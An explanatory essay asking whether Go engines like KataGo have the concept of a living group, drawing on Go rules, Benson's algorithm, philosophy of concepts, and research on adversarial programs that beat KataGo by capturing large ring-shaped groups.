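# What a learned system needs in order to have a concept, tested on Go engines and group life

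## What is group life in Go, and what would it be to have the concept of it?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 lines by 19, and try to surround more of the board than the opponent does. Computers played it badly for decades. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and later Go programs, called engines, are stronger still. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a way to beat KataGo, one of the strongest engines. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), describes an adversary, a program trained only to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of its games. Its best-known method is to capture a cyclic group, a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop around other stones. People can learn the method and play it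 unaided. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board*, Kellin Pelrine, an amateur who won 14 games with it, thought any human opponent would find the plan "easy to spot".

Someone who lost a ring of that size without reacting would seem not to understand what keeps stones on the board, and several people have said roughly this about the engines. In *Human Beats Top Go Computer*, a forum post on Pelrine's games, towforce attributed the losses to "misunderstanding the nature of a group of stones". Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weakness with further training, and wrote in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the best engines "fail to represent a feature (cyclic shapes) that amateur humans easily learn". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who contributed to the first attack, told the press in 2023 that such systems understand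 only the specific situations they have met before. He was more careful in his testimony to the US Senate, where he said that deep learning systems "may fail to generalize to situations different from those in the training data" (*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, 2023).

These remarks differ in strength. Russell's testimony is about generalisation, and he doesn't use the word "concept" in his remarks on Go. Tseng and colleagues are discussing a shape, and an engine could play very badly around loops because it misapplies a sound idea of life to them. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, gives the mildest description, saying only that the engines have "blind spots". A reader can easily take away a stronger claim from any of these, that the engines never had the concept of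 a living group and have been using some rule that usually agrees with it. To judge that claim, we need to know what a living group is.

### Capture, eyes and life

Players place stones on the intersections of the grid, called points, and do not move them afterwards. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines, not diagonally, form a chain. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and removes all its stones from the board. Most rule sets forbid a move that would leave the player's own stone without a liberty, unless the move captures something. Another rule forbids repeating an earlier position, so that two players cannot capture and recapture the same stone forever.

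A group is one or more chains that in practice live or die together. It is alive if the opponent cannot capture it when its owner answers correctly. The smallest useful example is in a corner. In the diagram, X is Black, O is White, and the dots are empty points. The left and bottom sides are the edges of the board, and White's stones are safe.

```
3  O O O O O
2  X X X X O
1  . . . X O
   A B C D E
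```

Black has one chain of five stones with three liberties, A1, B1 and C1. Suppose Black plays B1, leaving two liberties, A1 and C1, that are not adjacent. White cannot play at either point, because a white stone there would have no liberty and would capture nothing while Black's chain still had the other liberty. To capture the chain, White would have to fill both points at once, but the rules allow only one stone a turn. Each point is an eye, a space enclosed by a group that the opponent cannot safely fill, and Black's stones will stay on the board until the end of the game.

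Now suppose White moves first and takes B1. If Black replies at A1, only one liberty remains, at C1, and White plays there and captures everything. A reply at C1 loses to A1 in the same way. If Black plays elsewhere, White adds a stone at A1. Black can capture the two white stones by playing C1, but this leaves a space of only two points. White plays inside it again, and the space shrinks until White fills the last point. The five stones in the diagram can therefore live if Black moves first, but if White moves first they die however well Black plays.

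As the example shows, whether a group is alive depends on the position and everything that could follow from it under best play by both sides. The official Japanese rules similarly define stones as alive if the opponent cannot capture them, or if capturing them would let their owner put down new stones that the opponent cannot capture. This definition doesn't mention eyes. If Black's enclosed space had been four points in a row, Black would already be alive before making any eye, because whichever middle point White took, Black could take the other. Strong players usually predict how such sequences would end, agree that the group is alive or dead, and move on without playing them out.

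Fully forecasting whether a group will survive would often take an impossible number of variations, so players use the rule of thumb that a group with two eyes lives. The encyclopedia article *Go (game)* states this without qualification, calling a group with two or more eyes "unconditionally" alive. When two opposing groups lack two eyes and each can survive only by capturing the other, players call the fight a capturing race. They count liberties, since the side with more usually wins.

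Applying the rule of thumb requires telling real eyes from false ones. An empty point may have black stones on all sides, one of which belongs to a separate small chain. Once White fills that chain's other liberties, Black must either lose the chain or fill the point to save it, and either way the eye is gone. Players call such a point a false eye and learn to spot one by checking its diagonal neighbours. In the middle of the board, an eye is suspect if the opponent holds two of the four diagonals. On the edge, one is enough, and in a corner, the only diagonal determines whether the eye is real.

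### The part of life that a computer can prove

In 1976 the computer scientist David Benson published a method for proving, without trying out any moves, that some chains are alive. It identifies chains that are unconditionally alive, meaning that the opponent can never capture them even if their owner passes on every turn. This is a stricter property than life under best play.

The points not occupied by black stones, whether empty or white, form separate connected regions. These are the regions that Black encloses. A region is vital to a black chain if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that chain. The procedure for Black is as follows.

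1. List all of Black's chains and all the regions that Black encloses.
2. Strike off every chain that has fewer than two vital regions still on the list.
3. Strike off every region that has a struck-off chain somewhere in its wall.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a full round strikes off nothing. Every chain still on the list is unconditionally alive.

The reason it works is the corner example in general form. To capture a chain, White must fill all its liberties, and so must at some point fill one of its vital regions completely. The last white stone to go in has no liberty, because the region is full, and it captures nothing, because every chain in the wall has another vital region with a liberty in it. The move is therefore illegal. (Under rule sets that allow a player to put his own stones to death, the white stones come off and the liberties open up again.)

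When the procedure is run on the corner after Black plays B1, it finds one chain and three regions: A1, C1, and the rest of the board. A1 and C1 are vital, but the rest of the board is not, because it contains empty points that are not adjacent to the chain. Two vital regions are enough to keep the chain on the list. Before Black plays B1, the only vital region is the row of three points, so the procedure removes the chain from the list.

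Steps 2 and 3 also strike off false eyes, which is why the method needs more than one round. Suppose a main chain has one good eye and one false eye, and a separate small chain forms part of the false eye's wall. The first round strikes off the small chain because it has only one vital region, then the false eye because its wall includes a struck-off chain. That leaves the main chain with only one vital region, so the second round strikes it off too.

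The procedure's proofs always hold, but they cover few groups. It rejects the group with four points in a row, which any club player would call alive, because its owner must answer one attacking move to keep it alive. In *Benson's algorithm*, Raiko (2005) describes how he built the test into his program Go81, which, for example, never plays inside an area that the test has proved safe. He adds that a game may well end before the test can prove any stones safe. GNU Go, an older engine whose source code Debian distributes, looks for the same property by trial. It lets one side make any number of moves in a row, removes every chain that side can capture, and keeps what is left. Provable life in this sense covers groups that nobody would argue over, but not most of the judgements that decide games.

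### Where "two eyes live" gives the wrong answer

The best-known exception is seki, a standoff in which groups live without two eyes. Suppose a black chain and a white chain lie side by side, each hemmed in by safe stones of the other colour. Neither has an eye, and their only liberties are p and q, which they share. If Black plays p, Black's chain has only q left, and White captures it by playing q. If White attacks first, White loses in the same way. Neither player wants to start, so under best play both chains stay on the board to the end and are alive. If the rule of thumb were treated as a requirement, both would count as dead. Benson's procedure also leaves both off its list, because a player who could move twice in a row would capture the other side.

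The other exception, which players call the two-headed dragon, is the shape central to this dispute. It is a looped group that lives on two eyes, each of which looks false. It fits on a board of seven lines by five.

```
5  . X X X X X X
4  X O O O O O X
3  X O . O . O X
2  X O O O O O X
1  X X X X X X .
   A B C D E F G
```

White, in the middle, has ordinary eyes at C3 and E3 and is alive. Black's stones run around the outside in two chains, separated by the empty corners at A5 and G1. One chain goes along the top and down the right side, from B5 to G2. The other goes down the left side and along the bottom, from A4 to F1.

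White cannot capture either black chain, although anyone who relied on the players' test would judge Black dead. A5's diagonal neighbour, B4, is white, and so is G1's, F2, so the test counts both eyes as false. But a white stone at A5 would have no liberty, and both black chains would still have G1. A white stone at G1 would fail in the same way, because both chains would still have A5. White also cannot force Black to fill either corner, because White would first have to threaten a chain, and that would mean filling the other corner.

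Benson's procedure gets this right immediately. A5 and G1 are each vital to both black chains. The region in the middle is vital to neither, since its two empty points touch no black stone. Each chain therefore has two vital regions, so the procedure removes nothing from the list and both chains are unconditionally alive.

If "eye" means a space that the opponent cannot safely fill, the dragon has two eyes and the rule of thumb holds. But the diagonal check that people use to apply the rule fails. It covers only a few points around the eye, while whether the dragon's eyes are real depends on stones at the far end of the board, so one has to follow the chains all the way round. Dragons of this kind are rare enough that many players never meet one in a game, so players can rely on the diagonal check for years.

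### How KataGo chooses a move

David Wu first released KataGo as a free program in February 2019. Like AlphaGo before it, KataGo combines tree search with neural networks. Russell describes AlphaGo as a traditional game-playing system that explores a tree of possible future moves, using deep neural networks to pick which branches to explore and to evaluate the positions at the end of them.

KataGo's neural network is a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes in the board as a grid, with marks for black stones, white stones, recent moves, and moves that the ban on repetition makes illegal. The network is convolutional, so each layer computes new values for every point from the values at that point and its near neighbours. Information from the far side of the board arrives only after many layers, or through the extra steps that Wu added to pool values from the whole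 board. The network has several outputs, known as heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, in effect a list of moves worth considering. The value head estimates the chance of winning. The network also forecasts the score and which player will own each point at the end of the game. This ownership forecast is the closest thing in the program to a statement about which groups will live.

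The program chooses each move through a search that uses these outputs repeatedly. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of play that the policy head rates highly or that has turned out well so far, until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It runs the network on that position and uses the new estimate to update the averages for every move that led there. Each pass from the current position counts as one visit, and after a set number of visits the program plays the move it has examined most. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold of superhuman play for a KataGo network of December 2023 at 64 visits a move, and ran some of their tests at 65,536. In principle, enough search makes up for a bad estimate, because a line of play that ends with the stones being captured leaves the network little to misjudge. But the network's outputs determine which lines the search follows,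 so the search can easily miss a capture twenty moves away if the policy head gives the key moves almost no probability.

KataGo's network starts with random numbers and improves them by playing games against itself. After each batch of games, training adjusts the network so that its policy head comes closer to the moves the search settled on and its value head comes closer to the results. The improved network plays the next batch, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. Training uses no human games and no labels for living or dead groups. If the network sorts groups into living and dead, it does so because this helped it predict who would win. It has learned from the positions that arise when a strong player plays itself. Positions of a kind that hardly ever arose in those games are off-distribution, and training has done little to make the network handle them well.

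Nobody tells KataGo about life, with one partial exception. In his 2019 description of the program, Wu reports using a version of Benson's algorithm to avoid playing out captures inside provably safe territory, and to give the network a map of the areas the algorithm has proved safe as part of its input. That version of the network still had to learn about life in all other cases, which include nearly every group that players actually fight over.

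### What it would be to have the concept

Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is, and each of the three main positions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) leads to a different question about KataGo.

The first position, the default in cognitive science, holds that a concept is a mental representation, which stands for something and combines with other representations to form thoughts. To have the concept of life, KataGo would need an internal state that stands for a group's being alive and helps determine its moves. The second position holds that a concept is an ability. To have the concept of a cat is, roughly, to be able to tell cats from other things and draw certain conclusions about them. KataGo would need to be able to tell living groups from dead ones and act accordingly, for instance by not wasting moves on stones that are already safe.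 The third position treats concepts as abstract objects, the meanings of words, which exist whether or not anyone has grasped them. Christopher Peacocke, who holds a view of this kind, identifies each concept by the condition a thinker must meet to possess it. On his view, the question is whether KataGo meets the condition for "alive".

The choice matters most when a system's behaviour doesn't match its inner states. In Daniel Dennett's example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, it can make good sense to say that a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, even though its programmers know that it contains no representation with that content. A defender of the ability view can accept this description as it stands. A defender of the representation view will regard it as a convenient way of talking, and will add that the ability view explains little about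 the processes that produce the behaviour. In Go, the disagreement is about what a lost ring can prove. If the concept is the ability, the loss is a direct failure to exercise it, but if the concept is an inner state, the loss is only indirect evidence that the state is missing, because the fault might lie elsewhere in the program.

Psychologists have instead mostly studied what information people use when they classify things. They began with definitions but found that people seldom rely on them. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eleanor Rosch then proposed that people compare a new case with a prototype, a bundle of typical features, and she found that they classify untypical members of a category more slowly and less accurately. Later researchers added remembered examples and small theories of how things work, and most now accept that people use all of these. The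 encyclopedia therefore uses "concept" for the representation and "conception" for the information that goes with it.

That distinction already somewhat weakens the strong claim about Go engines. People who are slow to recognise a penguin as a bird still have the concept of a bird. Someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is mistaken, but on most current theories of reference the belief is still about arthritis. By the same reasoning, an engine might have the concept of life but a poor conception of it, one that is wrong about loops.

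The same encyclopedia entry also defines concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate, conscious thought, which excludes some representations that sort things into categories. English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds r and l, but the inner state that sorts them need not be available to deliberate thought, so it does not count as a concept. This definition would end the discussion too early, because KataGo would almost certainly lack every concept, including life, even if it never lost another ring. People who offer the lost rings as evidence must have a less demanding sense in mind. When researchers on animal behaviour ask whether a pigeon has a concept, for example, they often mean whether its responses generalise across a whole category.

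The dispute over Go needs a sense of "concept" close to theirs. A concept is a general way of classifying things that a thinker or system can apply to new cases and use in reasoning or action. Concept possession is whatever a system must be able to do, or contain, to have the concept. This definition leaves the choice between abilities and representations open, as it should, because that choice is part of the dispute.

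The rival explanation of the engines' skill is that they use a correlated heuristic, a rule that usually gives the same answers as the concept because the two go together in the training data, but gives different answers where they don't. In an interview for Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, Russell gave an example from image recognition. Programs had reached about 98% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, ahead of people who had spent weeks practising on the same categories. Researchers at MIT then found that in many cases the programs did just as well with only a few pixels from the border of the picture and none of the object. The programs had learned to use the backgrounds, which were correlated with the objects in the training pictures. Russell thought this was perfectly reasonable for the algorithm to do, and that seems right, since nothing in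 the training penalised it.

The check on diagonals is a simpler correlated heuristic that people use. It identifies eyes correctly in almost every game but fails on the two-headed dragon. Nobody concludes from this that club players lack the concept of life, presumably because a player who sees the dragon explained will trace the chains around, agree that they are safe, and recognise the next one. So using such a rule doesn't by itself settle whether a player or an engine has the concept. That depends on what else they can use when the rule fails.

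Three tests might show whether there is anything else. The first is whether the system gets unusual cases right, including kinds that were rare or absent in its training. The second is whether it can combine the concept with its other concepts, as the philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint requires of thinkers. The third is whether it represents the concept in internal states that affect what it does and that researchers can read, for instance with a probe (a small classifier trained on those states). A defender of the ability view will put most weight on the first test and may see no need for the third. For someone who takes concepts to be representations, the third test is the most direct, and the system's loss of a ring-shaped group in a game cannot settle whether it passes.

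## Where do strong Go engines misjudge group life?

The best evidence that KataGo misjudges large rings comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested whether an adversarial program could beat KataGo without becoming good at Go. They learned of the weakness only after the program had begun to exploit it. They mainly targeted the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating in 2022. KataGo's developers have since added ring positions to its training, so the win rates below describe the engines of that time.

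### How the adversary learned to win

The victim was frozen, so it didn't learn from its losses. The adversary could run the victim's network on any position, as anyone who downloads KataGo can, but had no access to its weights. The adversary's own network was small, started from random weights, and needed about a fiftieth of the victim's computation per position. It learned only from its own moves in games against the victim, not from self-play. When the adversary searched ahead, it used the victim's policy head to predict the replies. It could therefore settle on moves that a sound opponent would punish but KataGo would not.

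Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo, because a program that loses every game has little to learn from. They moved it on to stronger versions as its results improved. Towards the end, they also let KataGo search, using up to 131,072 visits per move.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained exploited a weakness that has little to do with group life. Under the scoring rules of these games, dead stones come off the board at the end only inside areas that Benson's method proves safe. KataGo, playing without search, would pass while far ahead, with hopeless enemy stones still in its territory, and lose because that territory didn't count. They patched KataGo so that it could not pass until its only remaining moves were inside its own provably safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 test games against the patched version.

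They then trained a new adversary against the patched victim, and this one learned to capture rings. Its training used about 14% as much computing as the victim's, and about 1 million games compared with the victim's 57 million. The adversary used 600 visits a move in the test games below.

| Victim's visits per move | Victim patched? | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
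| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that the victim plays like a weak professional with no search, and better than any human with more than about 128 visits. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a good home computer. The patch doesn't explain the losses, since the adversary did just as well without it. The last two percentages come from only 50 games each and could easily be off by ten points, but the adversary's win rate also fell with more search in tests at lower visit counts.

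Most of the games are lopsided. The team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists eight sample games against KataGo at 10 million visits. On a board of 361 points, the adversary won six of them by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives away most of the board while KataGo builds the ring, so the result depends on whether it captures the ring. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, it doesn't set up a ring and doesn't win.

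### A ring that a beginner might have saved

Wang and colleagues analyse one game in detail, in which the victim played Black at 1,600 visits a move. The adversary, White, opened so badly that Black's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10. A strong human in Black's place would also have had a large advantage.

At move 20 White began a small group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal judgement. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helped White later, because a player who is already strong in an area can usually ignore a few enemy moves there safely. At move 74 White started to use the small group as part of an encirclement. Over roughly the next hundred moves, Black's stones formed a loop around the group, cut off from the rest of Black's position, while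 White slowly closed in from outside.

The status of the inner stones and the status of the ring depend on each other. The inner stones are dead only if Black can eventually capture them, which Black can do only if the ring survives. A player who treats the inner stones as dead, and therefore counts the space inside as Black's, has assumed that the ring will survive, which White is contesting.

At move 189 Black could still have saved the ring, and with it a huge win. Wang and colleagues describe the saving moves as straightforward, and think that even someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. Black played elsewhere, and after that no defence worked, although the game went on for another 109 moves.

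In games like this one, the victim's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The high estimate is partly justified, because Black is winning with correct play until the last chance to save the ring. The estimate is plainly wrong between that last chance and the collapse, when the game is already lost but the network still predicts a near-certain win. This is evidence against one fairly harmless explanation of the losses, that KataGo's value head detects the danger and only its choice of move is at fault.

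The games that the adversary lost don't clearly show that the victim detected the threat. Wang and colleagues examined ten of them, and all contained a ring or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't. In the other six, the victim escaped by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting to another group. It may have detected the threat in those six, but Wang and colleagues point out that most of these moves would also have been normal ways to finish a game with a big lead.

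### What more search repairs

To test how much search is needed to compensate for the network's misjudgement of a ring, an expert player on the team picked ten games that the victim had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. The team then ran the victim on these positions with more visits. It chose a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. More search clearly helps, at visit counts that are practical to run.

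But these games came from an early version of the adversary, trained against victims that used no more than 256 visits. The finished version, trained against much deeper search, sets longer traps. Wang and colleagues took 25 of its wins against a victim using 10 million visits and counted the moves between the victim's last chance to prevent the capture and the quickest possible capture. The average was 8.4 moves, compared with 6.4 in a sample of games at the lower level of search. They also gave the victim a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits a move, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

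With around 200 legal moves a turn, there are more than two billion billion ways to play the next eight moves, so a billion visits can cover only a tiny fraction of them. KataGo has to rely on its network to choose which ones to search, and the network misjudges the position around a ring.

Without search, KataGo also misjudged groups that were not rings. Partway through its training, the adversary was already consistently beating the search-free victim by luring it into making one large group with few liberties. The adversary left many of its own stones around that group one move from capture, then took the group when the victim did not respond to its shrinking liberties. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not. This method won almost no games against the same victim at 4,096 visits. The adversary started to win consistently against a victim that searched only after it had switched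 to rings and learned to put more moves between the victim's mistake and the capture. So the network alone has trouble with large, crowded groups of several shapes, and search corrects most of these errors but not the ones involving rings.

### Other engines and human attackers

The adversary had only played KataGo, so its success might have depended on some quirk of that program. Wang and colleagues tested it, without retraining, against two other superhuman engines, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either engine. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of those of the engine it was playing.

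A person can adjust to a new opponent more easily. Pelrine, a member of the team, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. On the online Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available there. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits a move. Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai.

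His plan is to place a group where the engine is likely to surround it, surround the resulting ring, and make the capture certain before the engine defends. Meanwhile, he keeps enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The engines missed good chances to stop him. Leela Zero, for example, could have rescued its ring at move 156 by capturing one of the groups around it, but it never did.

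Pelrine even won after giving JBXKata005 nine handicap stones, so the program had nine stones on the board before his first move. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Pelrine's encirclement had many gaps, and at move 141 the program could easily have made a living group inside it or captured important stones, but it still lost everything.

A person can describe the weakness in Go engines in a few sentences, use it against different engines, and improvise, because it doesn't depend on an exact arrangement of stones or sequence of moves. Whatever the cause, the error affects a whole class of shapes that people can recognise. Image classifiers, by contrast, can fail when someone changes a picture in tiny ways that no person would notice, and the instructions for making those changes are a list of numbers.

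The adversary learned what KataGo in particular gets wrong and very little else, so it is bad at Go. Go ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan for experts. Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary on KGS for a month, and over more than 2,300 games its rank settled at around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. A team member who was new to Go also beat it.

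### What the same engines judge well

An engine that was generally poor at telling living groups from dead ones could not beat professionals, because nearly every serious game depends on such judgements. KataGo also copes with at least some of the exceptions to the two-eyes rule. Wang and colleagues show a position with a seki in one corner, where whoever moves first loses stones. Unpatched KataGo, at 128 visits, correctly passes and wins. The patched version, which isn't allowed to pass, has to play into the seki and loses its stones. One of their experimental adversaries learned to beat the patched version by repeatedly setting up such positions, but it lost to the unpatched one.

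In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested an 18-block KataGo network, a size first released in 2023, on 600 ordinary life-and-death problems to set a baseline for language models. KataGo had 200 visits per problem and scored a point if its first move matched the book's. It chose among four moves in one version of the test and could play anywhere in the other.

| Problems | Approximate human level | Right, four options | Right, free choice |
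|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 15 to 11 kyu | 97% | 49% |
| Medium | 3 kyu and stronger | 75% | 46% |
| Hard | 5 to 6 dan | 58% | 43% |

A tree search with the same budget but no neural network scored 33%, 32% and 22% with four options, and 5% or less with a free choice. The four-option test was probably a little harder for KataGo than for other programs, because Bai and colleagues drew some of the wrong options from KataGo's mistaken suggestions.

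The free-choice scores look low for an engine this strong, especially on problems for near-beginners. But they hardly fall as the problems get harder, so KataGo probably loses half its points for some reason other than difficulty. Each problem occupies one region of a full-size board, and KataGo plays to win the whole game, so it may often choose a move elsewhere. Bai and colleagues report this behavior in Logos, a language model trained on KataGo's games. If this explains the low scores, the four-option scores are the better measure of how well KataGo judges life.

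KataGo's mistakes on the rings seem strange given those scores. On ordinary problems, it gets nearly all the novice-level ones right and makes more mistakes on those that people also find harder. But it got the ring in the sample game wrong, a problem that a novice might have solved, even with eight times as many visits per move as in the test.

Endgame puzzles allow a stricter comparison, because a program can solve some of them exactly. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used positions in which most of the board is already secure and White, who moves next, can win by half a point with perfect play. With 100 visits, a strong KataGo network found a winning move in about 74% of 22 difficult original puzzles. On two larger, easier sets that the solver had generated from these and related puzzles, it succeeded in 98.3% of 126 positions and 99.7% of 371. When it played out positions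 from the set of 126 against the solver, with 500 visits a move, it won 90.8% of the time. These puzzles test life only indirectly, since nearly all the stones are safe from the start, but a player who often misjudged which stones were safe would keep few half-point wins.

More search did not fix every mistake here either. In one of the original puzzles, KataGo still chose a losing move after more than 200,000 visits. In another position, it found a winning move with a small search but switched to another move with a larger one. Husna and Müller trace some of the errors to long corridors of territory in which several moves have nearly equal values. Persistent errors therefore also occur outside rings, although a mistake here loses about a point, while losing a ring can change the score by more than a hundred.

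Wang and colleagues attacked the same network that Husna and Müller tested. Its training had already included some ring positions, but a retrained adversary still won 51 of 400 games against it at 4,096 visits. The two results are compatible because Husna and Müller measured how often the network errs on positions from a textbook and its continuations, while the adversary searches for the positions where the network errs most.

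### Other blind spots

Rings are one of a few known weaknesses that concern capture. The best known is the ladder, in which one player chases a chain diagonally across the board, leaving it only one escaping move at each turn. Whether the chain escapes depends on what it runs into at the far side. Beginners learn this early, but engines of several kinds misread ladders, sometimes even with thousands of search visits. Engines also occasionally miss that a very large group, their own or the opponent's, can be captured on the next move.

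KataGo largely avoids both errors because hand-written code works out ladders, counts liberties, and gives the network the results as part of its input. Some of its skill at judging captures therefore comes from its programmers. However, a network that received liberty counts still lost the rings.

Rare shapes also cause trouble for other programs. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines a specialised program that searches until it can prove a group unconditionally alive. The program solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the grandmaster Cho Chikun within five minutes each, and in one case it found a valid answer different from the one the book gives as the only solution. Yet its network misjudged some uncommon patterns. In one problem, Black lives by letting White capture some stones and then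 playing back into the space they leave. The network rated the move that led to the eventual solution at 0.13 and a slower alternative at 0.24, so the search mostly explored the alternative. Unlike KataGo with the rings, the program eventually recovered, helped by the problem being confined to one corner and by an exact test for when to stop.

People who worked with KataGo knew about this kind of weakness before anyone exploited the rings. *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the trading firm Jane Street's blog, lists blind spots for unusual shapes among the weaknesses of modern Go programs. It also describes training KataGo by self-play from positions in a notoriously difficult problem from the classical collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. According to *Igo Hatsuyôron 120*, a website that follows work on that problem, KataGo may have solved it by February 2022, after 11 months of training. Its 205-move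 main line stayed the same through the last seven months, despite repeated attempts to make KataGo explore alternatives. The website's author still allows that KataGo may have overlooked a crucial move.

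## What rule might the engines have learned instead?

Wu, KataGo's author, proposed a correlated heuristic that the engines might have been relying on in a forum discussion of the ring attack in early 2023. He suggested that the network adds up liberties in a way that gives the right total for a group that branches, but too high a total for a group that closes on itself. A network that counted far too many liberties for a ring would rate it as safe and leave it undefended.

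### Counting by relay

In a convolutional network, information moves from each point to its near neighbours, one layer at a time, and training adjusts each layer separately. Wu thinks training could easily settle on a simple scheme in which some of the values at each stone hold running counts of liberties, one for each direction. If a count of three arrives from the east at a stone with one liberty of its own, the next layer passes a count of four to the west. Another count travels from west to east in the same way. After enough layers, the counts that have reached a stone, together with its own liberties, cover the whole chain.

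Counting liberties this way works as long as the chain doesn't close on itself. There is then only one route between any two stones, so each liberty reaches each stone once. A ring has two routes between any two stones, and a count that has gone all the way round can start again. The counts don't record where a liberty was or which stones they have already passed, so the network can't remove the repeats.

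To see how many liberties the scheme finds for one stone, suppose the stone is in a ring of 12 with three liberties, each touching one stone. (This is a simplification, because on a real board the enemy stones inside the ring would need a liberty too.) The stones with liberties are one, three and five steps away clockwise, or 11, nine and seven steps away counterclockwise. Counts travel one stone per layer in both directions, so the count from a liberty at distance *d* reaches the chosen stone after *d* layers and again after 12 − *d*.

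| Step | What arrives | Total in the ring | Total if the ring is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nearest liberty | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | The middle one | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | The furthest one | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | The furthest one, by the other route | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | The middle one, by the other route | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | The nearest one, by the other route | 6 | 3 |

Nothing arrives at the even-numbered steps, so the total is still correct, at 3, after six steps. By step 11 it has doubled to 6. If the counts keep circulating, some liberty arrives at every odd step from then on, and the total reaches 20 by step 40.

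In the last column, an enemy stone replaces the stone directly opposite the one being judged. The other 11 stones now form a bent line with the same three liberties. Only one route leads to each liberty, and the total stays at 3.

The network could not avoid the error by stopping early, because a straight chain of 12 stones needs 11 steps to carry a count from end to end, and by then the count in the ring is twice what it should be. A rule that handled both shapes would have to track where each liberty came from, or how much of the loop a count had covered. Wu expects such a rule to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. Very small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such loops are common in the training games.

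### What the network might be counting

The relay explanation is hard to apply to KataGo, which lost its rings even though its network receives liberty counts as input. If the relay explains those losses, it must be adding up something that those counts don't include.

The engines may have learned to estimate how many moves the opponent needs to capture a group, which strong players care about more than the number of liberties. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of which is an eye, and the opponent can't safely fill the other without first connecting a stone nearby. Capturing the group then takes three moves rather than two. A network that is good at fighting has to estimate this number, and might do so by relay.

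The engines may also be counting a ring's eyes twice. Wu first framed his hypothesis around liberties, but he has since said that his own experiments point to the same misjudgement with eyes, and has recommended that researchers look there first. In the training games, groups with two or more eyes live almost regardless of what surrounds them, so an engine that counted a ring's single eye twice would judge the ring certainly alive. Overcounting liberties would have a less predictable effect, because a group with no eyes that is surrounded by living enemy groups usually dies however many liberties it has. Counting eyes twice would therefore fit better with the victim's near-certainty that it was winning.

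It matters whether the network overcounts liberties or eyes, because the relay replaces a correct count, and a count is only one part of judging whether a group is alive. If the network overcounts liberties but draws sensible conclusions from the total, its mistake is like that of someone who enters a deposit twice and gets the wrong bank balance, but still knows what a balance is. Overcounting eyes would be closer to a mistake about life itself, because players usually explain that a group is alive by pointing to its two eyes.

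### Breaking the loop

A participant in the forum discussion doubted that loops alone could explain the failures, because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that this supported his view, because if the network handles inner liberties when there is no large loop and fails when there is one, the loop must be causing the failure.

He illustrated this with three arrangements. In the first, a group surrounds some enemy stones and links back to itself, and the network misjudges it. In the other two, the enemy stones are just as thoroughly surrounded, but the surrounding group has a gap in its links, and the network judges it correctly. The gap need not let the inner stones escape, because stones that touch only diagonally are not linked. It also didn't seem to matter whether most of the liberties lay outside the surrounding group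 or between it and the stones inside. The network therefore probably doesn't just count any stones it has surrounded as dead, since it should then have gone wrong in all three cases.

Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons with pairs of positions that differ by one or two stones. They used the network without search, because looking ahead could hide its errors. They built the first pair by hand, with few moves left to play. Swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones breaks the loop but does not change the score, the liberties, the status of any group or the best next moves. The second pair comes from a game a team member played against KataGo. One stone changes colour, which alters the score by at most a point and doesn't affect who is winning.

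The ring is dead in all four of these positions. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently, although nothing a Go player would care about had changed.

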